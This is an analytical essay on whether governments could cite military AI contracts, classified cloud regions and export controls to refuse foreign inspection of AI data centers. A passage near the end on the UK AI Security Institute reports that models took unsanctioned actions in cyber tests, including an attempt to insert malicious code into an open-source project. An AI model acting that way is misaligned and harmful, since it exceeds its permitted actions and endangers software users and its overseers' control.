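The argument is strongest for the weights. A company would refuse to hand them over anyway, and the state has a truthful reason to support that refusal. But military use alone doesn't make weights too sensitive for foreigners. US defense contractors are allowed to use Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Commercial cloud companies serve closed models from data centers outside the US. The Air Force's older refueling tankers have engines from the same family as those on many Boeing 737s, and foreign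 mechanics service those 737s every day. The military can rely on a commercial product without treating every place that handles it as a military site.

The case is more mixed for test results. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the government version refuses less when handling classified material and is better at certain languages and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Tests of the public Claude would therefore be a poor guide to when the military's version refuses, which a rival would want to know. They would reveal more about general weaknesses, but foreign customers can already look for those by using the public service.

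Tests that the Pentagon helped design are much more sensitive. Under the 2025 agreements, it could give companies its own test datasets, and the scores would show which tasks the military cares about and where the model falls short. If a test draws out information about weapon design, the results could be classified for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon, even if the developer has no defense contract. Anthropic's complaint describes work in 2024 with the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment.

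The best public example of military information at an uncleared site is code. In the xAI posting, engineers on the unclassified side build the deployment tools, operating system images and network switch settings for classified facilities. The files then enter those facilities on physical media or through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. So an ordinary xAI office could hold a fairly good description of how a classified cluster is set up. But an inspector checking a training run would want the training code, which xAI could show without disclosing the deployment files.

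Workload logs could reveal military customers, or jobs such as the refinement of OpenAI's "Mission Models". Part 117 generally requires official review before a company publishes even unclassified information about a classified contract, although the company can usually disclose that the contract exists, its general subject and its total value. The logs would go to inspectors rather than the public, but the inspectors' findings might be published. Leaving customer names out of the logs would avoid most of this problem. The logs would still show each job's size and duration, which is most of what an inspector needs to spot a large training run.

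A defense contract makes a chip count almost no more sensitive. An inspector who counts 100,000 chips in a commercial hall learns the company's capacity, but not how many chips the Pentagon has on a classified network elsewhere. Power records are nearly as harmless unless the military relies on that hall. If it does, a surge in power use during a crisis could indicate military activity, though civilian use would obscure it.

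Interviewing cleared employees is difficult, as the case of OpenAI's embedded engineers showed, but the inspector could ask to interview uncleared employees instead. At xAI, cleared staff at classified sites communicate with the uncleared engineering team through approved channels, so the company already has to know who may receive which information. The uncleared engineers could answer many questions about commercial systems, and they have no secrets to reveal.

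The argument's fourth step therefore fails for a chip count in a hall with no classified equipment, which is probably the request that an agreement on computing power would need most.

### A small contract as cover for a large refusal

A government could still use a true reason for refusing part of an inspection as an excuse to refuse all of it. If it expected inspectors, it could sponsor the owner of its largest data center for a clearance, approve one secure room in each building, and object to every visit on security grounds. This would cost very little, since even the Pentagon's 2025 agreements were tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training site.

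The clearance rules would do little to stop this. The company must need access for a legitimate government purpose, but the government decides what is legitimate. It can also grant a limited clearance for a single contract, and under the eCFR rules the security agency will confirm that clearance only to the office that requested it. Another country would have no way to check. The company might welcome the excuse, because keeping inspectors out for military reasons would also protect its trade secrets.

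Lin found an apparent pretext, which is some evidence that the US government exaggerates security claims about AI companies, though the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon. After a ruling in Anthropic's favor, Emil Michael insisted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Officials who call Anthropic a risk would be in an awkward position if they closed its data centers to inspectors on the grounds that Claude was vital to the military. They might still do so, since their threats in February were just as hard to reconcile with each other.

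The main reply is that open abuse could undermine the agreement. If the US closed its largest data centers by giving each owner a small contract, China could do the same with its own companies, and the US would lose the access to Chinese data centers that it wanted from the agreement. Each side might then assume the worst about the other's closed data centers, or leave the agreement. Abuse on that scale would also be expensive at home. Secure rooms need approved alarms, cleared staff and regular security reviews, and companies would have to keep most of their foreign employees out.

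This reply is convincing if a government closes every hall to inspectors, but much less so if it closes only one in ten. If a plausible contract covered that hall, the refusal would look just like an honest one, and one large hall might be enough to hide a training run. The US and China also have no inspection agreement yet, so neither would break one by refusing inspections.

The diplomatic consequences would be a better deterrent if other governments could see when and why a hall was closed. If the parties had to list their closed areas when they signed an agreement, a host would find it difficult to explain a classified contract that appeared a month before an inspection, in a hall with no earlier classified work. Without such a list, the inspectors would have to take the host's word for when the secret work began.

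## The view that classified work stays apart from commercial data centers

A state has much less reason to keep inspectors out of a data center where models are trained if the secret work happens in a different building, on a different network, with different staff. The public evidence suggests that the Pentagon's AI suppliers mostly work this way. A developer trains a model in an ordinary commercial data center and sends a copy to a sealed one. An inspector concerned only with large training runs could ignore the sealed data center. Most of this evidence comes from cloud companies describing products they sell, and they have an interest in making the separation sound complete, although government accreditors also check it.

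### Secret and top-secret cloud regions

To open a classified region (a group of air-gapped data centers) for the intelligence agencies, a company needs approval for its computer systems under Intelligence Community Directive 503 and for its facilities under Directive 705. Data Center Dynamics described Directive 705's rules on construction, physical security and staff checks as strict. To hold the Pentagon's secret data, the region also needs authorization at Impact Level 6.

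| Company | Secret work | Top-secret work | What is public about the sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Regions opened in 2017 and October 2025 | Regions opened in 2014 and December 2021 | The oldest is in Northern Virginia |
| Microsoft | Three regions | Regions opened in August 2021 | The first two secret regions are over 500 miles apart |
| Google | Authorized for intelligence work in 2024 and Pentagon work in May 2025 | Authorized in 2024 | Agencies can host the equipment themselves |
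| Oracle | Pentagon agreement in May 2026 | Pentagon agreement in May 2026 | The Pentagon's announcement gave no locations |

Amazon describes its 2014 region as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches new ‘Top Secret’ region for government defense agencies* (2021) dated that region to 2017, perhaps confusing it with Amazon's first secret region, but FedScoop's *Amazon launches second region dedicated to ‘Top Secret’ government work* also gave 2014. On either date, Amazon opened it years before frontier developers had Pentagon contracts, so it can't have been an excuse to keep AI inspectors out. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, gave ordinary reasons for adding a second secret region: a backup if the first fails, and faster service for users in the western US.

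Microsoft's secret regions connect directly to classified networks and, according to Microsoft, are operated by cleared US citizens. Microsoft describes its top-secret regions as air-gapped. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) reported that the company's government clouds have their own data centers, staff and network fiber, separate from its commercial cloud. This detail is more useful to an inspector than a general promise of "dedicated infrastructure" because it specifies separate data centers, although these could still be on the same campus. Heise's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* described Amazon's government regions as physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud.

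Google instead sells an air-gapped copy of its cloud that agencies can host, control and manage themselves. Palmer announced the product's first approvals in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, and Palmer (2025) announced a further approval, at Impact Level 6. According to Google Cloud, Gemini can run on this product, using Nvidia systems available from Dell. An agency could therefore use Google's model in a government building far from any Google data center.

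Newer suppliers are also taking their equipment to accredited sites. CoreWeave, which rents chips to the biggest AI developers, had plenty of chips but needed clearance, so in July 2026 it agreed to work with Leidos, a defense contractor. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave will run its platform inside data centers accredited as SCIFs, the sealed facilities where agencies store and analyze classified intelligence. Leidos will handle the accreditation and security architecture.

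Developers also have practical reasons to keep classified work out of their training halls. Engineers constantly change the software on a training cluster, and many of them are foreign nationals. Putting classified equipment in the same hall would probably mean escorting uncleared staff and waiting longer for approval of each change. A developer racing its competitors would find it much easier to send a copy of the weights somewhere else.

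### How a model reaches a classified network

The first well-documented case is the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that Microsoft put on an air-gapped top-secret cloud in May 2024. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the project took 18 months. About 10,000 people could theoretically use the model, over a network that only the US government can access. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said the model was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. He said this kept it "clean", so it could not absorb one user's secrets and reveal them to another.

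Developers build newer models in much the same way. They train a model on a commercial cluster, which may take months, and may then adapt it for government users. Claude Gov, for example, refuses less often when it handles classified material. A developer could train this behavior using invented documents with classification markings, so the adaptation needn't involve secrets or take place at a classified site.

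Someone then carries the weights across the air gap on physical media or sends them through a data diode. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model, at least in Claude's case, and load it onto chips inside the classified region. Other companies' software connects it to users and their files. For Claude, Palantir ran the secure software platform and Amazon ran the cloud service (Fortune, 2026).

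When an analyst asks a question, the software can add classified documents to the prompt, which the model reads without changing its weights.

Little comes back to the developer across the air gap. The developer already has the original weights, so it doesn't need the military's copy. It may hear that the model is bad at reading a certain kind of report and try to fix this in the next training run. An inspector could still measure the size of that run without learning why the developer wanted the improvement.

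OpenAI's 2026 agreement fits this one-way picture less easily. OpenAI says it deploys its models only through the cloud and never on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as those in vehicles or drones. This makes inspection easier, because the models stay in a limited number of data centers. But OpenAI also says it can independently verify that the military respects OpenAI's limits, partly by running and updating classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests.

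To do that on an air-gapped network, the classifiers would have to run inside it. Cleared OpenAI staff could read the results there, or an official could approve a summary for release. Either way, the training halls would become no more sensitive, as long as the classifiers' results weren't sent to them.

### Government versions on unclassified networks

A government version of a model isn't necessarily classified. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for agencies to run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts, mainly for sensitive but unclassified work. ChatGPT Mil, a later version, joined GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, along with Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that both had cleared Impact Level 5, an unclassified level. The Pentagon expected staff to use ChatGPT Mil for documents on planning, policy, logistics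 and administration.

GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is about 170 times the number who could have used GPT-4 on Microsoft's top-secret cloud in 2024. The comparison is rough, because it compares actual users with potential ones from two years earlier, and an intelligence analyst may use a model far more than someone filling out travel forms. But it suggests that most people in the military who use AI do so on unclassified systems. A government couldn't claim that those users' prompts were secret, but it could still object to an inspector reading them.

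### Classified and commercial capacity compared

The US government doesn't publish how much computing power it has on classified networks. One of the best clues is a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, in a lawsuit about air pollution. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports Stanley's statement that users of Maven, the targeting and intelligence system, process nearly two billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day on the top-secret network. Stanley put the daily total at roughly 1.5 billion words, or up to 6 million pages.

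This averages about 23,000 tokens a second. If 100 servers with eight AI chips each shared the work, each server would process about 230 tokens a second, well within what current machines can do. Together, the servers would draw one to two megawatts. xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, received 150 megawatts from the grid in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI*. By this estimate, Maven's use of AI on the top-secret network would need about 1% of that site's grid power.

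The estimate leaves out other military systems, the intelligence agencies' own use, and any spare capacity for busy periods. Total classified capacity could easily be ten or twenty times greater. Even then, it would be smaller than this one commercial site, and xAI has since built a second, larger one across the state line in Mississippi.

Amazon's plans could change this comparison. The company has announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction due to start in 2026. That is almost nine times the grid power of the first Colossus site. The total covers Amazon's secret and top-secret regions as well as GovCloud, which is unclassified. Amazon hasn't published how it will divide the capacity. If a third of it went to one top-secret site, that site would have more than 400 megawatts, probably enough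 for a frontier training run.

Customers could also use it to train and customize models, because Amazon lists tools for both among the services it will offer. Demand for classified computing also seems to be growing. Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* that in June 2026 Amazon launched a cloud service for contractors' classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. A contractor that rents this service may need fewer classified computers on its own premises, which would help keep its other sites open to inspection. But as more work moves into the sealed regions, inspectors who visit only commercial ones can learn less about the country's total capacity.

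Inspectors can therefore ignore classified regions only while those regions are too small for the training runs that an agreement would limit. They are probably still too small in 2026. If Amazon builds what it has announced, an agreement may need a way to account for computing power that inspectors can't see.

### Plans to train on classified data

The Pentagon also plans to use classified sites for some training. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a defense official told MIT Technology Review that the department was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on secret material, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Earlier contracts had allowed such training only for older models that analyze images. Nothing public shows that the new training has begun, and the official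 said the Pentagon would first test how well models did with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

The Pentagon would train a copy of the company's model in an accredited data center. It would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also described a secure data center already approved to host classified projects. This arrangement would keep the secrets out of the developer's commercial data centers, provided the trained copy's weights also stayed in the classified one.

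Adapting models at classified sites would end the division in which commercial sites train models and classified sites only run them. Adapting an existing model usually takes far less computing than creating one, so the first projects would probably be too small to matter for a limit on frontier training. The problem would arise if the Pentagon later used a large classified site for months of further training that inspectors couldn't see.

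The boundary can also move when a company converts a commercial machine to classified use. Manson reported that Microsoft's work on the top-secret GPT-4 included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. It isn't clear what that machine had done before, and Microsoft may have used it only for testing. But if it had served commercial customers, a hall that inspectors could once have visited may have become closed to them within 18 months.

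### Developers' own hardware at military sites

Some developers supply computers as well as models. The US Air Force worked with Google and General Dynamics Information Technology, a defense contractor, to deploy a rugged, transportable version of Google's air-gapped cloud. Kobuke, who works in Google's public sector business, said it lets small teams process data classified up to secret when their communications are poor or cut off. xAI has also advertised for engineers to install and repair equipment at classified sites.

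In both cases the hardware goes to the classified site, so it doesn't bring secrets into a commercial one. An inspector counting all of Google's chips would miss those in a transportable machine at a remote air base, but such a machine is far too small to train a frontier model. xAI's classified facilities could be larger, and their size isn't public.

### The dispute over xAI's Mississippi data center

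The strongest evidence against this view comes from the lawsuit in which Stanley made his declaration. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI for running dozens of gas turbines without a permit to power a data center in Southaven, Mississippi. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) puts the data center's cost at $20 billion. The data center is a commercial site, part of the Colossus complex where xAI develops Grok.

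On June 15 the government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut the power to AI work that supports military operations. Stanley said in his declaration that if the plant closed, xAI would lose capacity to train future versions of Grok, including the Grok Gov Model that the military uses. He said this would impair the Pentagon's ability to carry out its national security mission.

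Here a senior official says that the military depends on a commercial training site, and the separation of networks does nothing to change that.

News reports differed on whether the military's copy also runs in Mississippi. The Tom's Hardware headline placed it there, at Colossus 2. Terrill's account of Stanley's declaration makes this unlikely for classified work, because Stanley said that Maven's users work on the top-secret network and that the Mississippi site is needed to develop future versions. The government's public statements did not clearly distinguish the military's copy from the Mississippi site. Kanu (2026), in *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*, reported the government's argument that national security depends on both the military's version of Grok and the data centers behind it.

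The government was arguing about electricity, however, which is a weak basis for refusing an inspection, because an inspector who counts chips doesn't turn off the power. The lawsuit also suggests that the government will reveal a good deal about military AI when it suits its purposes. To show how important Grok was, Stanley disclosed the daily volume of AI use on a top-secret network and said that US forces had used Grok to help strike 2,000 targets in the first four days of fighting in Iran. After these disclosures, the government would find it hard to argue that the number of chips in xAI's commercial halls was too sensitive for an inspector to know.

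The government's argument would be much stronger against inspectors who could halt a training run, because they would threaten the Pentagon's supply of new models in the way Stanley described. The US might therefore accept inspectors who only counted chips but refuse any agreement that let them close the site. The government has kept pressing its case against the NAACP. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in October the Justice Department filed a claim asking the court to declare that the government can end the group's lawsuit.

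xAI's other site shows why the owner's military contracts are a poor guide to what happens inside a building. By June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, the company was renting out the first Colossus data center to Anthropic. If the US closed that site to inspectors because its owner supplies the military, it would be protecting the computers of a company that the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk.

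## The view that governments would refuse inspection with or without contracts

In June 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its classified systems, the Commerce Department cited national security in barring foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. If a government regards every frontier model as a strategic asset, it has a reason to keep foreigners away from developers that do no defense work. Moving classified work to a separate building would then do little to open the commercial buildings to inspection.

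Nobody appears to have made this argument about inspection. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) comes closest, with a remark about Washington treating frontier models as "national-security assets it can switch on and off", but the remark concerns licensing. An argument about inspection would start from what the models can do. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to an attacker, whoever paid for it. A rival with the weights could run its own copy, and a rival that learned how the developer trained the model could build something similar. Canceling the developer's defense contracts would reduce neither danger. A government that won't share such a model with a close ally would hardly let a rival's inspectors into the data center where the developer is training the next one.

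### The June directive against Anthropic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, in early June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people from using its hacking abilities, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the government's concern. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.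 Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security noted that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identified two legal provisions in the Anthropic letter:

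- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which restricts exports for military-intelligence uses by users from a set list of countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The military-intelligence rule was an odd choice for a ban that also covered British and Canadian users, and the letter to the developer didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models enabled. Two House members from each party asked Commerce for the factual basis and whether any other developer had received such a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

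Using a model is also unlikely to count as exporting it, because the user receives answers but never the weights. As the Harvard Law Review pointed out, the Commerce Department's export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one either. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. Rozenshtein thought export controls applied most clearly to the weights themselves.

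Handing the weights to a foreign inspector would probably be a release under the existing export rules, so the government could demand a license without stretching the law. But the rules treat a foreigner's visual inspection as a release only if it reveals controlled technology, and an inspector who walks past closed server cabinets to count chips learns very little about how to build what is inside. A government could still try to block that visit with a new letter, but its legal case would be weak.

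On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the directive, allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He explained that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

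### Vetting and staged releases

Ten days before the directive, Trump signed an executive order whose written terms were much milder. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring their hacking abilities. The order prohibits using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

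The framework covers models according to what they can do, whether or not the developer has a defense contract. Because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, a Pentagon agency could hold a classified assessment of a company's main commercial product even if the company had never worked for the military.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported about 20 approved customers, and The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials approved them one by one. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI cited no legal order and objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Quartz (2026) observed that a government-chosen customer list went beyond the voluntary review Trump had signed three weeks earlier.

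By July the practice seemed to be spreading. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews, cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were now deciding which companies got the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the White House called participation "voluntary" but CNBC's sources disagreed.

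Only the June 12 directive clearly had the force of law. The rest relied on requests that companies chose not to refuse, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described as "No law. No process. No oversight." Such informal pressure would complicate an inspection agreement. If officials privately asked a company to turn inspectors away, the company could present the refusal as its own decision, and the other country would have no government order to challenge.

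### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests leading models before release if their developers volunteer them. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, so a foreign government's staff had early access to a model that the US soon afterwards withheld from all foreigners.

The arrangement broke down in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the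 report the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official's explanation began, "Because they're American companies". This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a government would refuse inspection even without contracts, because the official justified the delay in giving partners the models by the companies' nationality and did not mention their military work.

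The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is harder to reconcile with the record. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to models that the two companies had launched on September 22. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on September 28, describes tests the institute ran on an OpenAI model before the model's public release. The official's statement and the institute's report could both be true if US agencies had already finished with that model. In that case, the request was for US agencies to go first, and Britain would still have got access later.

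On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), though neither the White House nor the companies had commented. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and added that the restored access also covered Google DeepMind's models. On December 1 the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it had tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't test the models this way, so the institute still has much deeper access than the public, at least at OpenAI.

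### Anthropic as a test case

The restrictions on Anthropic did not ease as it lost its military work, though they should have if defense contracts were the reason the US was protective of a developer's models. The June directive came three months after Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and by the time of the September request, most of Anthropic's classified work had gone to other suppliers. OpenAI received the same request while its classified work was growing, so the two companies' very different standing with the Pentagon made no visible difference.

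This is decent evidence that the US will restrict a developer's models while pushing the developer out of defense work, but it doesn't show what would happen to a company that had never done defense work. Anthropic still had government users, reportedly including the NSA, and the Pentagon had not finished replacing Claude. OpenAI and Google, the other developers involved in the September episode, also had Pentagon contracts.

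Anthropic's quarrel with the administration also makes it an unusual case. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the June directive as another punishment for the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the directive by recalling that he had thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. If the directive was a punishment, the contract dispute helped cause it, and Anthropic would be a poor example of a government acting for reasons unrelated to contracts.

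The government was also worried about hackers, which might explain its actions without any theory of strategic assets. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Bessent and other officials to warn them about Fable 5, which Amazon's researchers had used to obtain information that could help in cyberattacks. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined.

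Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the directive had a factual basis. Other observers were less sympathetic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had warned for months that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly.

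Whoever was right, this worry was about what people could do by using the model, and better safeguards could ease it. The worry doesn't apply to an inspector who never uses the model.

The British episode has another possible explanation of the same kind. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the institute had admitted that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A government might reasonably want outside testers to take more care after that. But no public reporting connects the incident to the September request, and the US official gave a different reason.

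### Withholding a model and closing a building

Withholding a model from a foreign tester is different from refusing inspectors entry to a building. The June directive, the Sol release and the September request controlled who could use certain models, not who could enter a data center. No foreign inspector had asked to enter one.

The British testers wanted to run the newest models, sometimes with the safeguards off, to find out how dangerous they were. Short of the weights themselves, few kinds of access would reveal more to an outsider. An inspector counting chips would learn nothing about how well a model can hack. The US has allowed Britain the more revealing access for most of the institute's existence, so US behavior in September is weak evidence that it would refuse to let inspectors count chips.

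The delays in 2026 were also short. Their stated purpose in September was to secure American systems first, so officials would have had no reason to keep Britain waiting once they had done that. But a government that closes a hall to protect a military secret could keep it closed for as long as the secret mattered, possibly for decades.

Inspectors from China would worry the US far more than testers from Britain would. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a government has good reason to fear that an inspector near the servers might plant a device or recruit an employee. But a country that can already steal the weights over a network gains less from using an inspector, whose visit would at least be visible.

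British testing was also a favor that the US could suspend with little harm to itself, but if it turned away Chinese inspectors, it would risk losing its own access to Chinese data centers.

Strategic importance alone does not usually lead governments to refuse inspection either. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations is about as strategic as a civilian site can be, since similar equipment can make material for bombs, yet international inspectors routinely visit such plants in Brazil, Japan and the Netherlands. Those governments accepted the visits because they wanted the benefits of the agreement that required them. Governments could accept inspection of data centers for the same reason, although neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in this yet.

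### What a contract adds to a refusal

At present the US government needs no special reason to keep foreign inspectors out, because they have no right to enter and companies can refuse them. Once a government has signed an inspection agreement, it has to justify any exception on legal grounds, and a defense contract makes that much easier.

The Commerce Department's experience in June shows how hard it is to improvise a legal basis. Its reading of the export rules drew a bipartisan letter from Congress within six days and a lawsuit within eleven, and the department withdrew the controls after eighteen days. A government that relied on a classified contract would have much firmer support, because the rules on who may see classified information are decades old, officials apply them every day, and some judges, like the D.C. Circuit majority, may defer to the Pentagon.

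A contract also gives a powerful agency a reason to object. If the military had not used Grok, the Pentagon would have had little reason to comment on xAI's turbines in Mississippi. The Commerce Department has more mixed interests. It is supposed to promote American exports as well as restrict them, and a long ban on a leading American model would have hurt the industry. That may be part of why the department relented so quickly.

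The June executive order weakens this reply somewhat. Because the NSA director now judges which models are covered, a Pentagon agency has an interest in every highly capable American model, with or without a contract. The agency's assessments are classified, and a government could cite them to refuse an inspector who asked for the results of tests on a model's hacking abilities. They would be a poor reason to close a data center to inspectors, though, because the NSA's holding a classified assessment doesn't place classified information in the building where the developer trains the model.

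Ending a company's defense work probably wouldn't persuade a reluctant government to open the company's data centers to inspection. But the contracts would give the government a reason for refusing that a court or another country would find harder to dismiss as an excuse.

### China's military-civil fusion

China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also supports this view. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired a commission to oversee it since 2017. The policy aims to have companies, universities and the armed forces share technology, staff and facilities. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work. An AI developer in China might therefore help the military without anything resembling a Pentagon contract, so an inspector could infer very little from the absence of one.

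The Chinese government has also used export law to control civilian AI. In August 2020, while the US was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, China added personalized recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. The owner then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm. As with the Fable directive, a security-minded state controlled a commercial product that it had not bought for its military.

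China's military-civil fusion policy is a more reliable guide to what the leadership wants than to what happens at any given facility. Many Chinese AI companies may do no military work at all. The policy also doesn't show that China would refuse inspectors, since nobody has asked to send any.

American officials have long cited China's policy of military-civil fusion as a reason to treat civilian Chinese technology as potentially military. If China closed a commercial data center to inspectors on military grounds, it would confirm that suspicion and give the US more reason to insist on inspection.

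China may worry less than the US about inspectors stealing model weights, because several of its leading developers publish theirs. A chip count could be much more damaging. The US restricts the sale of its best AI chips to China, and American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling them. An inspector might find thousands of restricted chips in a large Chinese data center, and the US government could use the count to trace the sellers and tighten its controls. China would therefore have a strong incentive to refuse inspection even of an entirely civilian building.

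## Whether military and commercial computing are moving into the same buildings

Inspectors can do a good deal without going near the Pentagon's classified work, as long as that work stays in its own data centers. This would change if the government put commercial AI data centers on military bases, or gave the military a section of a commercial one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) listed "No colocation with sensitive military facilities" among the steps that would make an agreement easier to check. They warned that inspections, and chip tracking in general, may become much harder if AI data centers are part of military installations, because sensitive information is more likely to leak.

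The recommendation is a minor one, taking up a few lines in the appendix of a long catalog. Scher and Thiergart rated it highly feasible within one to two years. In November 2024, following it would mostly have meant continuing existing practice, since AI companies were building on private land. The US government has since moved in the opposite direction.

Secrets could leak in two ways at a shared site. If the military has its own section of the data center, an inspector might learn something about the work done there. Even without a military section, the inspector might see something else on the base, such as an aircraft or a weapons test. Locking the military section deals with the first problem, and a separate entrance from a public road deals with the second.

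### Federal land and "critical defense facilities"

In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department each to find at least three sites where companies could build data centers for frontier AI. President Trump revoked that order in July but kept the plan to use federal land. In his own order, he directed the military to "identify suitable sites on military installations" and lease land to private developers, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*. The order applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, including training. Federal land offers space, room for power plants and faster permitting, which are useful to developers whether or not the work is secret.

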